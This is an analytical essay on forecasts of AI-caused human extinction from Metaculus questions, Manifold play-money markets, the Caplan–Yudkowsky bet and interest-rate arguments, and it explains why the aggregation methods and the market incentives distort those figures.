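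| 2024 | 30% | 35% | 68% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Late 2024 | 35% | 30% | 57% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Autumn 2025 | 35% | 27% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.8% |

Forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In late 2024 the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 50% on population, from 10% to 66.6% on cause, and from 24% to 88% on severity. Multiplying the three low ends gives a 0.36% chance of near-extinction from AI, and multiplying the three high ends gives 29%.

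Multiplying medians can also produce a number that few forecasters would endorse. Suppose Ann answers the questions on population, cause and severity with 10%, 80% and 80%, Ben with 60%, 5% and 50%, and Cal with 35%, 35% and 10%. Multiplying each person's answers gives their estimates of near-extinction from AI, which are 6.4%, 1.5% and 1.2%, with a median of 1.5%. But the medians for the three questions are 35%, 35% and 50%, which multiply to 6.1%, four times as much. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead. The problem is worse on Metaculus because different people answer each question. In 2024 the question about cause had 368 forecasters, while the one about severity had only 226 at about that time.

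The forecasts about causes are not entirely consistent either. In an early essay on the series, Metaculus attributed 66% of the danger to AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and 27% to three other groups of causes, leaving 7% for anything else. But at one later point the community predictions were 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 21% for other risks, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 132%, although a catastrophe can have only one principal cause. Scaling them down to total 100% would cut AI's share from 34% to 26%, and any probability calculated by multiplying by that share would also fall by about a quarter.

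### Asking directly

Three other questions ask about extinction, or something very close to it, in one step.

Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, by far the most popular of the three, opened in November 2017 and covers extinction from any cause. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same threshold as the tournament. The event counts if it would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year, which is a looser test of causation than Ragnarök's "principally". *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) has no fixed date and instead counts from the arrival of artificial general intelligence, as determined by another Metaculus question.

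| Question | Date | Forecasters | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | July 2019 | – | 1% | 8% |
| | 2023 | – | 1.4% | – |
| | March 2024 | – | 2% | – |
| | January 2025 | 1,285 | 1% | – |
| | November 2025 | about 1,700 | 1% | – |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | January 2025 | 44 | 1% | 19.1% |
| | October 2025 | 76 | 2% | – |
| Extinction within five years of AGI | October 2024 | 70 | 1% | 13.2% |
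| | Early 2025 | – | 7% | – |
| | October 2025 | 142 | 2% | – |

The 2019 values come from Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates. Values from the extinction question's first twenty months are missing, as are separate Ragnarök answers from before about 2021. The two narrower questions opened in July and August 2024, so they have no forecasts from before ChatGPT's release.

In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1% across 44 forecasters. If everyone counted equally, their answers added up to 840 percentage points. The lower 22 answers were at most 1% each and contributed no more than 22 of those points, so the other 22 must have averaged at least 37%. The mean would be almost the same if eight people had answered 99.9% and the remaining 36 had answered 1%. In either case, a sizeable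 minority was extremely worried, which the published median did not show.

The mean is too easily swayed to be a better summary of so small a group, but the median is not very stable either. On the question about the five years after AGI, the median started at 1%, rose to 7% and fell back to 2% within about a year, according to Metaculus. No obvious piece of news would justify both moves. They more likely came from new forecasters joining a small group, especially as recent forecasts count for more.

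The oldest question has a large crowd, which makes its forecast steadier but may not make it more accurate. In January 2025 a quarter of its forecasts were at 0.1%, the lowest answer Metaculus accepts, and another quarter were at 8% or more. Some people at 0.1% may have been following the joke about strategy. Others may have believed the chance was one in a million but had no way to enter a number that low.

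### 0.3%, 3.66% and 12.16%

In or after 2024, a reader could find three very different Metaculus figures for the risk of human extinction or near-extinction this century. The direct question gave a 0.3% chance of extinction. The Ragnarök series implied a 3.66% chance of a 95% fall in population using the Metaculus Prediction, and 12.16% using the community predictions. Both Ragnarök figures cover every cause, not only AI. The 3.66% figure equals the sum of the near-extinction column in Tamay's table for September 2023.

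The largest figure is about forty times the smallest, partly because the methods differ. The 12.16% and 3.66% figures use the same Ragnarök questions, so the 3.3-fold difference between them comes from weighting and extremising, or from changes between the dates of the two readings. Extremising pushes any answer below 50% toward zero, and the effect compounds when several of these answers are multiplied. Extremising can't be the only reason, because it should push answers above 50% upward, yet in 2023 Tamay's weighted figures implied 55% on severity, while the community prediction was around 75%. Forecasters with better records were apparently less pessimistic than the rest.

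Another part of the gap exists because the forecasts cover different events. Humanity could survive a 95% fall in population, and in October 2025 Metaculus users gave only a 22% chance that it would die out within twenty years of falling below 400 million people. Multiplying the two Ragnarök figures by 22% reduces 12.16% to 2.7% and 3.66% to 0.8%. The second result is within a factor of three of 0.3%, so the forecasts contradict each other less than they first appear to.

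The remaining difference probably comes from who answered and how carefully. The direct question attracts well over a thousand people, many of whom may not have answered the others. People can also quickly answer it "almost certainly not", while for the Ragnarök questions they have to assume that a catastrophe has already happened and then consider how bad it gets. In 2024 the means of the Ragnarök answers were fairly close to the medians (36.1% and 30% on population, for example), whereas on the direct questions the mean could be nineteen times the median. The 0.3% forecast was also unusually low, as the same question stood at 2% in March 2024 and 1% in January 2025.

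Differences between the events can't explain every inconsistency between forecasts. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, but a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause. Both can be right only if humanity would often survive in tiny numbers until 2100 after such a disaster. Survival would take a good deal of luck, since biologists' estimates of the smallest population that can sustain a species in the wild have a median of about 4,000. A simpler explanation is that different groups made the forecasts, with 76 people answering one question and about 1,700 the other.

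Another Metaculus question implies a much higher risk. It asks how the existential risk from artificial general intelligence depends on when it arrives. In early 2025 forecasters put the risk at 50% if it arrived between 2025 and 2030, 29% for the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060 and 8% for the rest of the century. Many forecasters then thought arrival before 2030 about as likely as not, so that period alone implies a risk of around 25%. Unlike the population questions, this one also covers a permanent loss of control that people survive. That could account for much of the difference from Ragnarök's 6.6%, but only if forecasters thought such outcomes several times as likely as near-extinction.

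Metaculus (2020) also asks whether the arrival of AI far more intelligent than people will go well, meaning that widely held moral ideals continue to direct the course of history. The community prediction fell from 65% in about 2021 to 50% by 2023, and was still 50% in October 2025. An outcome that fails this test isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe, since a world run by a dictator might recover. But anyone who cares about humanity's control over its future as well as its survival would be wrong to take 1% or 2% as Metaculus's estimate of the danger.

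The deadline of 2100 leaves out relatively little of the forecast risk. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last person would die. In early 2025 the median answer was 2046, and forecasters gave about a one in four chance of a date after 2100.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Tamay's weighted estimate of an AI catastrophe doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, from 3.06% to 6.16%, and the estimate of near-extinction slightly more than doubled. This was not simply a general rise in gloom. The chance of catastrophe from biotechnology fell from 2.21% to 1.52% over the same period, and AI's share of the total for all causes rose from 32% to 49%. (A figure of about 6% for AI also circulates for the summer of 2022. It is close to what the community predictions implied, so it probably reflects the other method of averaging.)

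ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two public statements of 2023 all appeared between those dates and could explain the doubling, but two readings fifteen months apart can't separate their effects from one another or from a change in who was forecasting. The forecasts had also moved a lot before any such events. In August 2019, Metaculus (2019) asked when the odds of an AI catastrophe would either halve or double. The median guess was November 2022, but the change happened by 1 March 2020. The record doesn't show whether the odds halved or doubled. Since a change of this size could occur within about six months without a well-known cause, the doubling from 2022 to 2023 is weaker evidence that forecasters were reacting to the news than it seems.

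The community predictions are stronger evidence, because the increase lasted. The implied chance of an AI catastrophe was 5.3% in about 2021 and between 9.5% and 13.2% in every later row of the table. It rose because forecasters came to think both that a catastrophe was more likely and that AI was more likely to be the cause if one happened. The forecast on the direct question about extinction rose from 1% to 2% by March 2024 and then returned to 1%, so that question alone would suggest that ChatGPT made no lasting difference.

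The community prediction that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of people rose from 51% in about 2021 to 75% in 2023, then fell to 25 to 30% by autumn 2025. As a result, the implied chance of near-extinction from AI returned almost to its level of about 2021, even though the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe had nearly doubled. Forecasters may have begun to picture disasters such as an AI-assisted pandemic instead of a takeover by machines. The fall may also reflect different views among new forecasters, since the number of people answering grew by about a third between late 2024 and autumn 2025.

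In the most recent figures, from June 2026, 468 forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Combined with the 35% chance of a catastrophic fall in population forecast the previous autumn, this implies about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The June forecast predates the July break-in at Hugging Face and the September resignations and warnings, so it doesn't reflect any effect they had on forecasters' views.

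## Manifold's markets on AI and human extinction

Manifold is a website where users bet play money, called mana, on questions that anyone may write. Traders who disagree with a price have to stake mana to change it, whereas Metaculus forecasters can enter a probability without staking anything. In theory this makes a price more trustworthy than a poll, because people who are wrong lose mana to people who are right. This works tolerably well for questions that settle soon, but largely fails for questions about human extinction.

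### How trades set the price

Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana. Users can earn or buy more but can't exchange it for cash. In a yes-or-no market, a YES share pays one mana if the event happens and a NO share pays one mana if it doesn't. A YES share and a NO share are therefore worth one mana together, so if YES costs 0.14, NO costs 0.86 and the site displays a 14% chance.

Software sells shares from a pool, so a trader doesn't have to wait for someone to take the other side of a bet. Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the simplest version, in which the number of YES shares in the pool multiplied by the number of NO shares must stay constant. Suppose the pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares, with a product of 6. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total, or 40%. A trader spends one mana on YES. The software turns the mana into one share of each kind, which makes 4 YES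 and 3 NO, and then gives the trader 2 YES shares to bring the product back to 6. The pool now holds 2 YES and 3 NO, so the price of YES has risen to 60%.

Manifold uses a refined version of this rule and first matches trades against other users' standing offers, but the simple version shows how easily one person can move a small market. If a pool holds 1,000 shares of each kind, the price is 50%, and one trader can push it down to 14% by spending about 1,480 mana on NO.

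The person who wrote the question normally decides the outcome, though moderators can overrule a bad decision.

### Prices for 2030 and 2100

The market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" stood at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders, according to Manifold's listing *Markets by James Dillard*. The January 2025 prices below come from the related questions shown on Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*. The other early 2025 prices come from the blog post *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*.

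| Question | Date of price | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2026 | January 2025 | 1% |
| Before 2030 | January 2025 | 4% |
| Before 2030, Martin Randall's market | Early 2025 | 5% |
| Before 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky's market | Early 2025 | 13% |
| Before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 (four markets) | Early 2025 | 12–13% each |
| Before 2100, James Dillard's market | June 2026 | 14% |
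| Extinction, if superintelligence arrives by 2030 | Early 2025 | 32% |

The price for 2100 barely changed between early 2025 and June 2026. The price for 2030 may have fallen a good deal before that. In about 2023, a trader called jack argued under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* that 14% was not absurd. At a constant yearly risk, a 14% chance would have fallen to about 11% by early 2025 because less time remained, but the price was 4 or 5%.

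To defend the 14%, jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts: a 50% chance of a weak form of general AI by the start of 2027, 48% that superintelligence would follow within three years, 50% that the transition would go badly, 75% that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, and 40% that humanity would then die out. The product is 3.6%, but jack thought the true figure was much higher because these events tend to occur together. For example, if general AI arrives early, superintelligence probably follows faster.

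The four prices for 2060 to 2150 are nearly identical, which implies almost no danger in the ninety years between the first deadline and the last. The more likely explanation is that few traders on Manifold had any reason to care about the difference between the deadlines. The prices would also make sense if traders expected superintelligence soon and thought it would either kill everyone quickly or not at all, but Metaculus forecasters, asked when an AI extinction before 2300 would happen, gave about a one in four chance of a date after 2100.

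Traders also left a contradiction in place. Under the same market, jack pointed out that extinction from any cause before 2030 was priced lower than extinction from AI before 2030, even though the first includes the second. Anyone could have bought NO on AI and YES on any cause, and made a sure, small profit if humanity survived. But each pair of shares would have tied up nearly one mana until 2030 to earn the difference between the two prices.

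### Why the price can stay wrong

A YES share on human extinction normally pays out only when nobody is left to collect. The market on extinction from any cause is an exception because it counts only biological humans, so YES holders could still collect if everyone had moved into computers. Another user has opened a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve such markets correctly.

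One might expect traders to buy NO until the price of YES fell to zero. They don't, because NO shares tie up mana that could earn something elsewhere. Let *p* be the price of YES, *T* the number of years until the market closes, and *r* the yearly return a trader could get on other uses of the mana. A NO share costs 1 − *p* and pays 1 at the end. If the trader invests the same amount elsewhere, it grows to (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^*T*. Buying NO is therefore better only if

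*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*).

For a NO share to return 5% a year, YES must be priced at about 18% in a market that closes in four years and about 97% in one that closes in 75. If YES is priced at 14% and the deadline is 2100, a NO share costs 0.86 and earns about 0.2% a year.

The formula doesn't include the trader's own estimate of the danger. If humanity dies out, her NO shares and her savings are equally worthless, so she compares them only in the futures where she survives. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely therefore has the same break-even price as someone who thinks it impossible. Below that price, neither has a financial reason to buy and hold either NO or YES. A market on extinction by 2100 could stand at 2% or 80% without offering either of them a worthwhile profit.

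Traders can still profit by selling before the market resolves. Someone who buys YES at 14% and sells at 20% makes a profit whether or not humanity survives. But she is betting on what other traders will think, and their opinions may not match the actual danger.

Markets on other distant events can also be mispriced, though less severely than markets on extinction. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that traders with better uses for their money stay out, which leaves fewer trades and less accurate prices. The blog post *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* says that traders' impatience pushes low prices up and high prices down, and suggests this is why a market can show a 3% chance that Jesus will return within the year. In extinction markets, the upward pressure on low prices is opposed by downward pressure, because YES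 shares can't pay out if humanity is extinct. Adding or subtracting a few points therefore can't correct the price.

### Loans and interest

An *r* of 5% is far too low for a skilled Manifold trader. Under Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one user reported making about 4,000 mana a month with a net worth of about 121,000, or roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the break-even price for a four-year market is 74%. Skilled traders, who are best able to correct a price, therefore have the least reason to spend their mana on markets that resolve years away.

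Manifold has tried to fix this by lending users part of what they have bet, interest-free, until the market settles. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that this hardly helps. In its example, a trader stakes 100 mana on a fair coin flip that settles in a week, and values mana 1% less for each day of waiting. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to her without loans and −6.6 with them. If the site instead paid 1% interest a day, the bet would be worth −0.07.

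The post is right that such loans can't fully make up for the wait, but a week is too short to show their effect on extinction markets. If a trader can borrow back 1% of her remaining stake every day, she has recovered about 97% of it after a year. With a 5% return elsewhere and no cap on borrowing, this lowers the break-even price from 18% to about 1.6% for a four-year market, and from 97% to about 34% for a 75-year market. The 75-year price is still high because one mana in 75 years is worth less than 0.03 mana today.

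Manifold caps these loans, however. In April 2026, users without a paid membership could borrow at most the value of their holdings minus their debts, and at most 5% of that on any one market. Once a trader reaches the overall limit, mana tied up in a long-term market is again unavailable for other bets. One user complained in January 2026 of seeing returns of over 5% on a three-year market with "no way to invest". Paying members can borrow more at 0.03% a day, but this compounds to about 11.6% a year, so it makes sense only for short-term trades.

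Interest would be a more direct remedy. If a site paid 5% a year on open bets, it would offset a 5% return elsewhere and bring the break-even price to about zero. Manifold introduced such interest but removed it in January 2026, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. The real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest, which Polymarket says is meant to "keep long-term pricing accurate". But loans and interest only make NO bets more attractive, so they can't help someone who believes in the danger and wants to profit from being right.

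### A poll weighted by mana

Defenders of these markets can reply that mana is only play money, so people use it to say what they think. Manifold says that its traders compete for prestige and a sense of progress. Prices in early 2025 give some evidence that traders aren't just seeking a return. The break-even price for a market closing in 2030 was then about 22% at a 5% return, yet traders had pushed the price down to 4 or 5%. Some may have used loans or expected to resell, but many presumably bought NO because they thought the price was silly. Others must have bought YES for similar reasons, or the price would have gone lower.

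The price in a Manifold market on AI extinction may be an opinion poll in which people with more mana can cast more votes. A reader commenting on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, called them "mana-weighted polls". If that is right, the price should roughly match the results of other polls.

Manifold's 14% for 2100 is much higher than most expert medians. It is nearly three times the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023, although their question was broader. It is also seven times the 2% that Metaculus showed in October 2025 for near-total extinction from AI, and over thirty times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The closest matches are the American public's median of 15% and the researchers' *mean* of 14.4% for the next hundred years. The match with the researchers' mean makes some sense, since a few very worried people with plenty of mana can raise a market price, just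 as a few very high estimates can raise a mean. It may also be luck, because Manifold's traders are neither AI researchers nor a random sample of Americans.

Weighting votes by mana could improve the poll, since accurate traders accumulate more of it. But users also get mana by buying it, inviting friends and betting every day. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their estimates of the long-range risks. *Manifold Markets Isn't Very Good* argues that Metaculus's method of weighting people directly by their record is better, and cites AI extinction markets as clear examples of Manifold's failures. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Even if that held for extinction, the error would be as large as the January 2025 price for 2030.

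The two markets on extinction by 2030 have different prices, 5% and 13%, which is another reason to treat them with caution. Randall's market pays in the ordinary way, so people who bet YES can't collect if they are right, because they will be dead. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem by planning to cancel his market in 2027 and return everyone's mana. He hoped traders would bet on how the price would move before then, so that YES buyers could gain while still alive.

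*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* says that YES buyers could cash out their profit before the cancellation. But under Manifold's current rules, the site takes back any profit from earlier sales when it cancels a market, so traders can use that mana only until then. The design removes the bias toward NO by removing nearly all the lasting rewards for being right, which makes the market even more like a poll. The 13% may be higher for that reason, or because people who share Yudkowsky's fears were more likely to find his market.

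### The leaked statement of May 2023

Manifold's traders did much better on questions about AI risk that were settled within days. On 20 May 2023, the user Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The Center for AI Safety was then collecting signatures for its one-sentence statement on extinction, which it planned to publish on 30 May.

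Traders who knew nothing about the statement quickly pushed the May market down from 50% to 10%. The user Firstuserhere, who worked on AI and suspected something was coming, kept buying YES, at first in bets of around 300 mana, or $3. Quinesweeper began buying YES the next day. Some traders then worried that Quinesweeper planned to declare a false YES, until Manifold's staff promised to correct it if that happened.

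The center privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, later explained that an early leak could have reached journalists before its press release was ready. Quinesweeper sold the YES shares, hid the market from the site's listings and asked Manifold about deleting it. Staff replied that they had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and suggested quieter measures such as hiding comments. Traders noticed the hidden comments and became more curious. The center never contacted Manifold directly, and the staff learned whose secret it was only after publication.

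By 23 May, a user called Hyperion had seen the statement, the names of the signers and the release date, and had told two others. All three bet heavily on YES. They flooded the comments with jokes to make the buying look like a prank, and some insiders agreed not to push the price above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. Jack, one of the site's best forecasters, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but unsure about the date. On 29 May, Jack put the chance for May at 55%. Jack bet against May and for June and July, and lost a good deal of mana on the May bet.

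Katja Grace of AI Impacts had signed the statement and heard when it would come out. She stayed up refreshing the center's page until the statement appeared, then bought YES at 10:06 a.m. Her purchase moved the price from 59% to 92%. The center announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30.

People who knew the secret could collect their winnings within days, so they traded, and careful outsiders such as Jack could infer it from their trades. Even so, the May price was only 59% half an hour before the announcement, although several traders had known the date for a week. An extinction market has no insiders who know the date, and nobody could spend the winnings from a correct bet on extinction.

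The incident also showed that an accurate price can do harm. Outsiders gained little from learning of the statement a week early, but the center risked losing control of its announcement. Manifold's staff later apologized for the stress.

### Markets that can pay out

Bets on extinction can work if one side pays in advance, but these are private agreements. Manifold users have tried markets on substitute events that would leave someone alive to collect.

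The most popular substitute for a market on extinction is a market on a smaller disaster. Small plagues and wars tend to be common, and larger ones steadily rarer. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, the chances of a thousand, a million and a hundred million deaths would help estimate the chance of eight billion. In early 2025, according to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, traders put the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 at 55%, and of one that kills at least 10,000 at 56%. These prices are inconsistent, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Both markets had fewer than 15 traders.

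A third market gave a 32% chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. Unlike the first two, it also counted harm that people deliberately caused with AI. Damage in dollars is hard to define. One reader asked whether the roughly $1 trillion fall in technology shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model became popular would count as a disaster. The post's author thought the question writers had more direct harm in mind, but two of the markets didn't clearly exclude a fall in share prices.

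Yudkowsky objected to the premise of Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which stood at 5% in March 2025 with seven traders. He commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, and that the market could pay out only in the unlikely case where half a billion people die and Manifold keeps operating. If he is right, a low price on medium-sized disasters is not reassuring, because AI would go from killing hardly anyone to killing everyone with little in between. Another trader asked which part of his reasoning implied such a sudden jump. The usefulness of these markets depends on the answer, and a record of small disasters wouldn't settle the question, because his theory allows for those too.

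Markets on more distant outcomes attract even less interest. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* covers when rogue AI will first kill a million people. Its prices implied a 36% chance by 2050 and 78% by 2100, but only eight people had traded, so these figures are weak evidence of the risk. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* uses the Forecasting Research Institute's questions on how earlier events would change the risk. Its prices implied a 66% chance that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 if an AI catastrophe before 2050 met an insufficient response, and a 4% chance otherwise. Only two people had traded. The earlier events could settle within decades, but the final payment still depends on whether humanity survives.

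Another user proposed asking experts in 2100 what probability people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075. The market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, stood at 38% with 17 traders, and it cannot resolve until 2100. One trader objected that hindsight would distort the answers, because the poll can take place only if humanity survives. Another reasonably replied that people can judge how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was, even though it ended without a nuclear war.

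Markets on what people will say can resolve much sooner. Kendiukhov has opened markets on whether Yudkowsky will ever say he is more than 50% or more than 90% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a market on whether the median estimate for that outcome will exceed 5% in AI Impacts' next survey.

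The price of that last market was 64% in March 2026, with 29 traders, according to an earlier copy of Manifold's page, and 69% in May, with 49. These prices look high, because a median of exactly 5% counts as NO, and the median was exactly 5% in every published round, even in 2022, when almost half of respondents answered 10% or more. Part of the price also reflected uncertainty about which survey counted, rather than about researchers' beliefs. For months, traders were unsure whether the "next" survey meant the 2023 one, which had already come out at 5%. The market's creator then chose the 2024 survey and extended the deadline to wait for its results. Those results will settle the market, but they will show only how researchers answered a questionnaire.

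## Interest rates and private bets on the end of the world

Someone who expects the world to end can bet on it if the other side pays first, since nobody could collect winnings after extinction. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can spend the money in the meantime, and Caplan profits if he is right.

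### A loan to a pessimist

The full terms, published in Caplan (2017), make this a bet on extinction rather than on existential risk more broadly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", even if an AI has taken control of everything else. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world using an AI under their control.

It is tempting to work out a probability from these terms. Let *p* be the chance of doom and *r* the yearly return on other savings after inflation. The lender then seems to break even when

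(1 − *p*) × 200 = 100 × (1 + *r*)^13.

*p* is about 35% if other savings earn 2% a year and about 6% if they earn 5%. So even on this simple view, Caplan's willingness to lend shows only that he puts the probability of doom below a limit somewhere between 6% and 35%, depending on what he could earn elsewhere.

It may not show even that, because the right-hand side of the equation assumes that savings keep their value after the end of the world. If Caplan would otherwise have saved the $100 until 2030, the probability of doom is irrelevant to the comparison, as it is for Manifold's traders, and he gains whenever the bet's return of 5.5% a year beats the return on his other savings. Caplan recognized this and called the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". The figures of 35% and 6% apply only to a lender who would otherwise have spent the money immediately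 and who wants 2% or 5% a year, respectively, for waiting.

Yudkowsky's side is also hard to interpret. He borrowed at 5.5% above inflation. However likely he thought doom was, he should have preferred a cheaper bank loan if he could get one, since the bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from its value as a public debate, the bet was simply a loan, much like a mortgage, which would also go unpaid if the world ended. Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help humanity survive. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

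The lender also faces the risk of default. Unlike doom, default leaves him alive with his other savings intact. For a lender who would otherwise have saved the money, 35% and 6% are therefore the chances of *default* at which he breaks even. One commenter thought the most important question was whether both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's credit risk was related to his beliefs, which makes sense because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for 2030.

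Greg Colbourn, who is also very worried about AI, later accepted the same terms for a larger sum: Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation. Colbourn then made a similar bet for €10,000 that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom, while his opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Two people who disagree that much would both find a wide range of terms attractive, so the terms they chose are weak evidence of either one's exact view. Colbourn also wanted the sum to be large enough to show he was serious, which is a reason to accept worse odds.

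### Why expecting doom should raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the bond market already contains a huge bet on the end of the world. A person who buys a thirty-year government bond gives up money now for money later, which would be useless if humanity had died out and nearly useless if AI had made everyone very rich. If many people expected either outcome, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

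A standard formula from economics summarizes the argument:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

- *r* is the real interest rate over some period, meaning the rate after subtracting expected inflation.
- *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. It includes both impatience and the yearly chance of being dead.
- *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to a lean present and a rich future.
- *g* is the growth rate that people expect.

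With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

Extinction enters the formula through *ρ*. Suppose people see a 20% chance that humanity dies out within thirty years, spread evenly over the period. The yearly risk *h* then satisfies e^(−30*h*) = 0.8, so *h* is about 0.74%, and the interest rate should rise by about the same amount. Over thirty years, an extra 0.74% a year compounds to 25% more money, which exactly offsets the 20% chance of not living to spend it.

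Most estimates of existential risk would have a much smaller effect. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years at 5%. Even if all of that were extinction, it would add only 0.05 percentage points to interest rates, too little for anyone to notice. If investors shared Geoffrey Hinton's December 2024 estimate of 10 to 20% within thirty years, rates would rise by 0.35 to 0.74 points. His September 2026 estimate of about 10% within ten years would add about one point to the rate on a ten-year bond.

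### What Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded

The real interest rate on thirty-year US government debt was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In the autumn of 2021, Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-protected bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Its buyers were locking in a loss after inflation, which would be odd if they expected to be dead or very rich before the bond matured.

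Chow and colleagues used their model to calculate the interest rates implied by a well-known forecast of AI progress. The forecast put the chance that transformative AI would arrive at 2% a year at first and 4% later. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Chow and colleagues assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. The model's thirty-year rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years would have added 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years would have added 13.

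Real interest rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, and were not pricing it as especially likely even within thirty to fifty. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used similar reasoning to argue that investors did not expect it by 2043.

This conclusion concerns when AI will transform the world, not whether it will kill everyone. Raising the chance of extinction in the model from 0% to 100% moved the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because people have little reason to save whether they expect to be very rich or dead. A very high interest rate therefore couldn't show which of the two investors expected. A low rate is evidence against both, if the theory is right and investors have considered the question.

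The theory has much better evidence for growth than for extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates tended to come before periods of faster growth. But those records go back no further than 1985. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the original post, points out that both rates and growth have drifted downward over the decades. The correlation may therefore reflect two long trends rather than many separate observations. Good investment opportunities might also raise rates first and growth afterwards, without anyone saving less.

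Chow and colleagues' academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), partly addresses this criticism. It adds surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries and finds that real rates tend to rise when forecasters raise their growth forecasts. Bursts of valuable patents, which give people a reason to expect growth, have a similar effect.

For extinction, Chow and colleagues had to rely on studies of how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see. But savers have no evidence about AI risk as clear as a genetic test.

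### Traders who have no opinion, or no way to profit

In the most prominent comment under the original post, a reader argued that market prices reflect only what traders have considered, and that traders' "heads don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". Another reader added that Jane Street, a trading firm where many people know the arguments about AI, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates.

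Defenders of the argument replied that too much money was at stake for everyone to ignore the question. Chow and colleagues estimated that if real rates were three percentage points too low, people who bet against US government debt could make about $1 trillion when the market corrected. The commenters then argued about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of them had been stocking up on supplies two weeks before share prices began to fall on 20 February 2020. One defender thought the market had lagged behind the consensus of such people by only a few days.

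The claim that traders never think about AI was reasonable in January 2023 but is much less so today. The bond investment firm PIMCO now publishes analysis of how AI affects interest rates. Its analysis concerns growth, though, and an investor can think hard about AI's effect on productivity without considering extinction.

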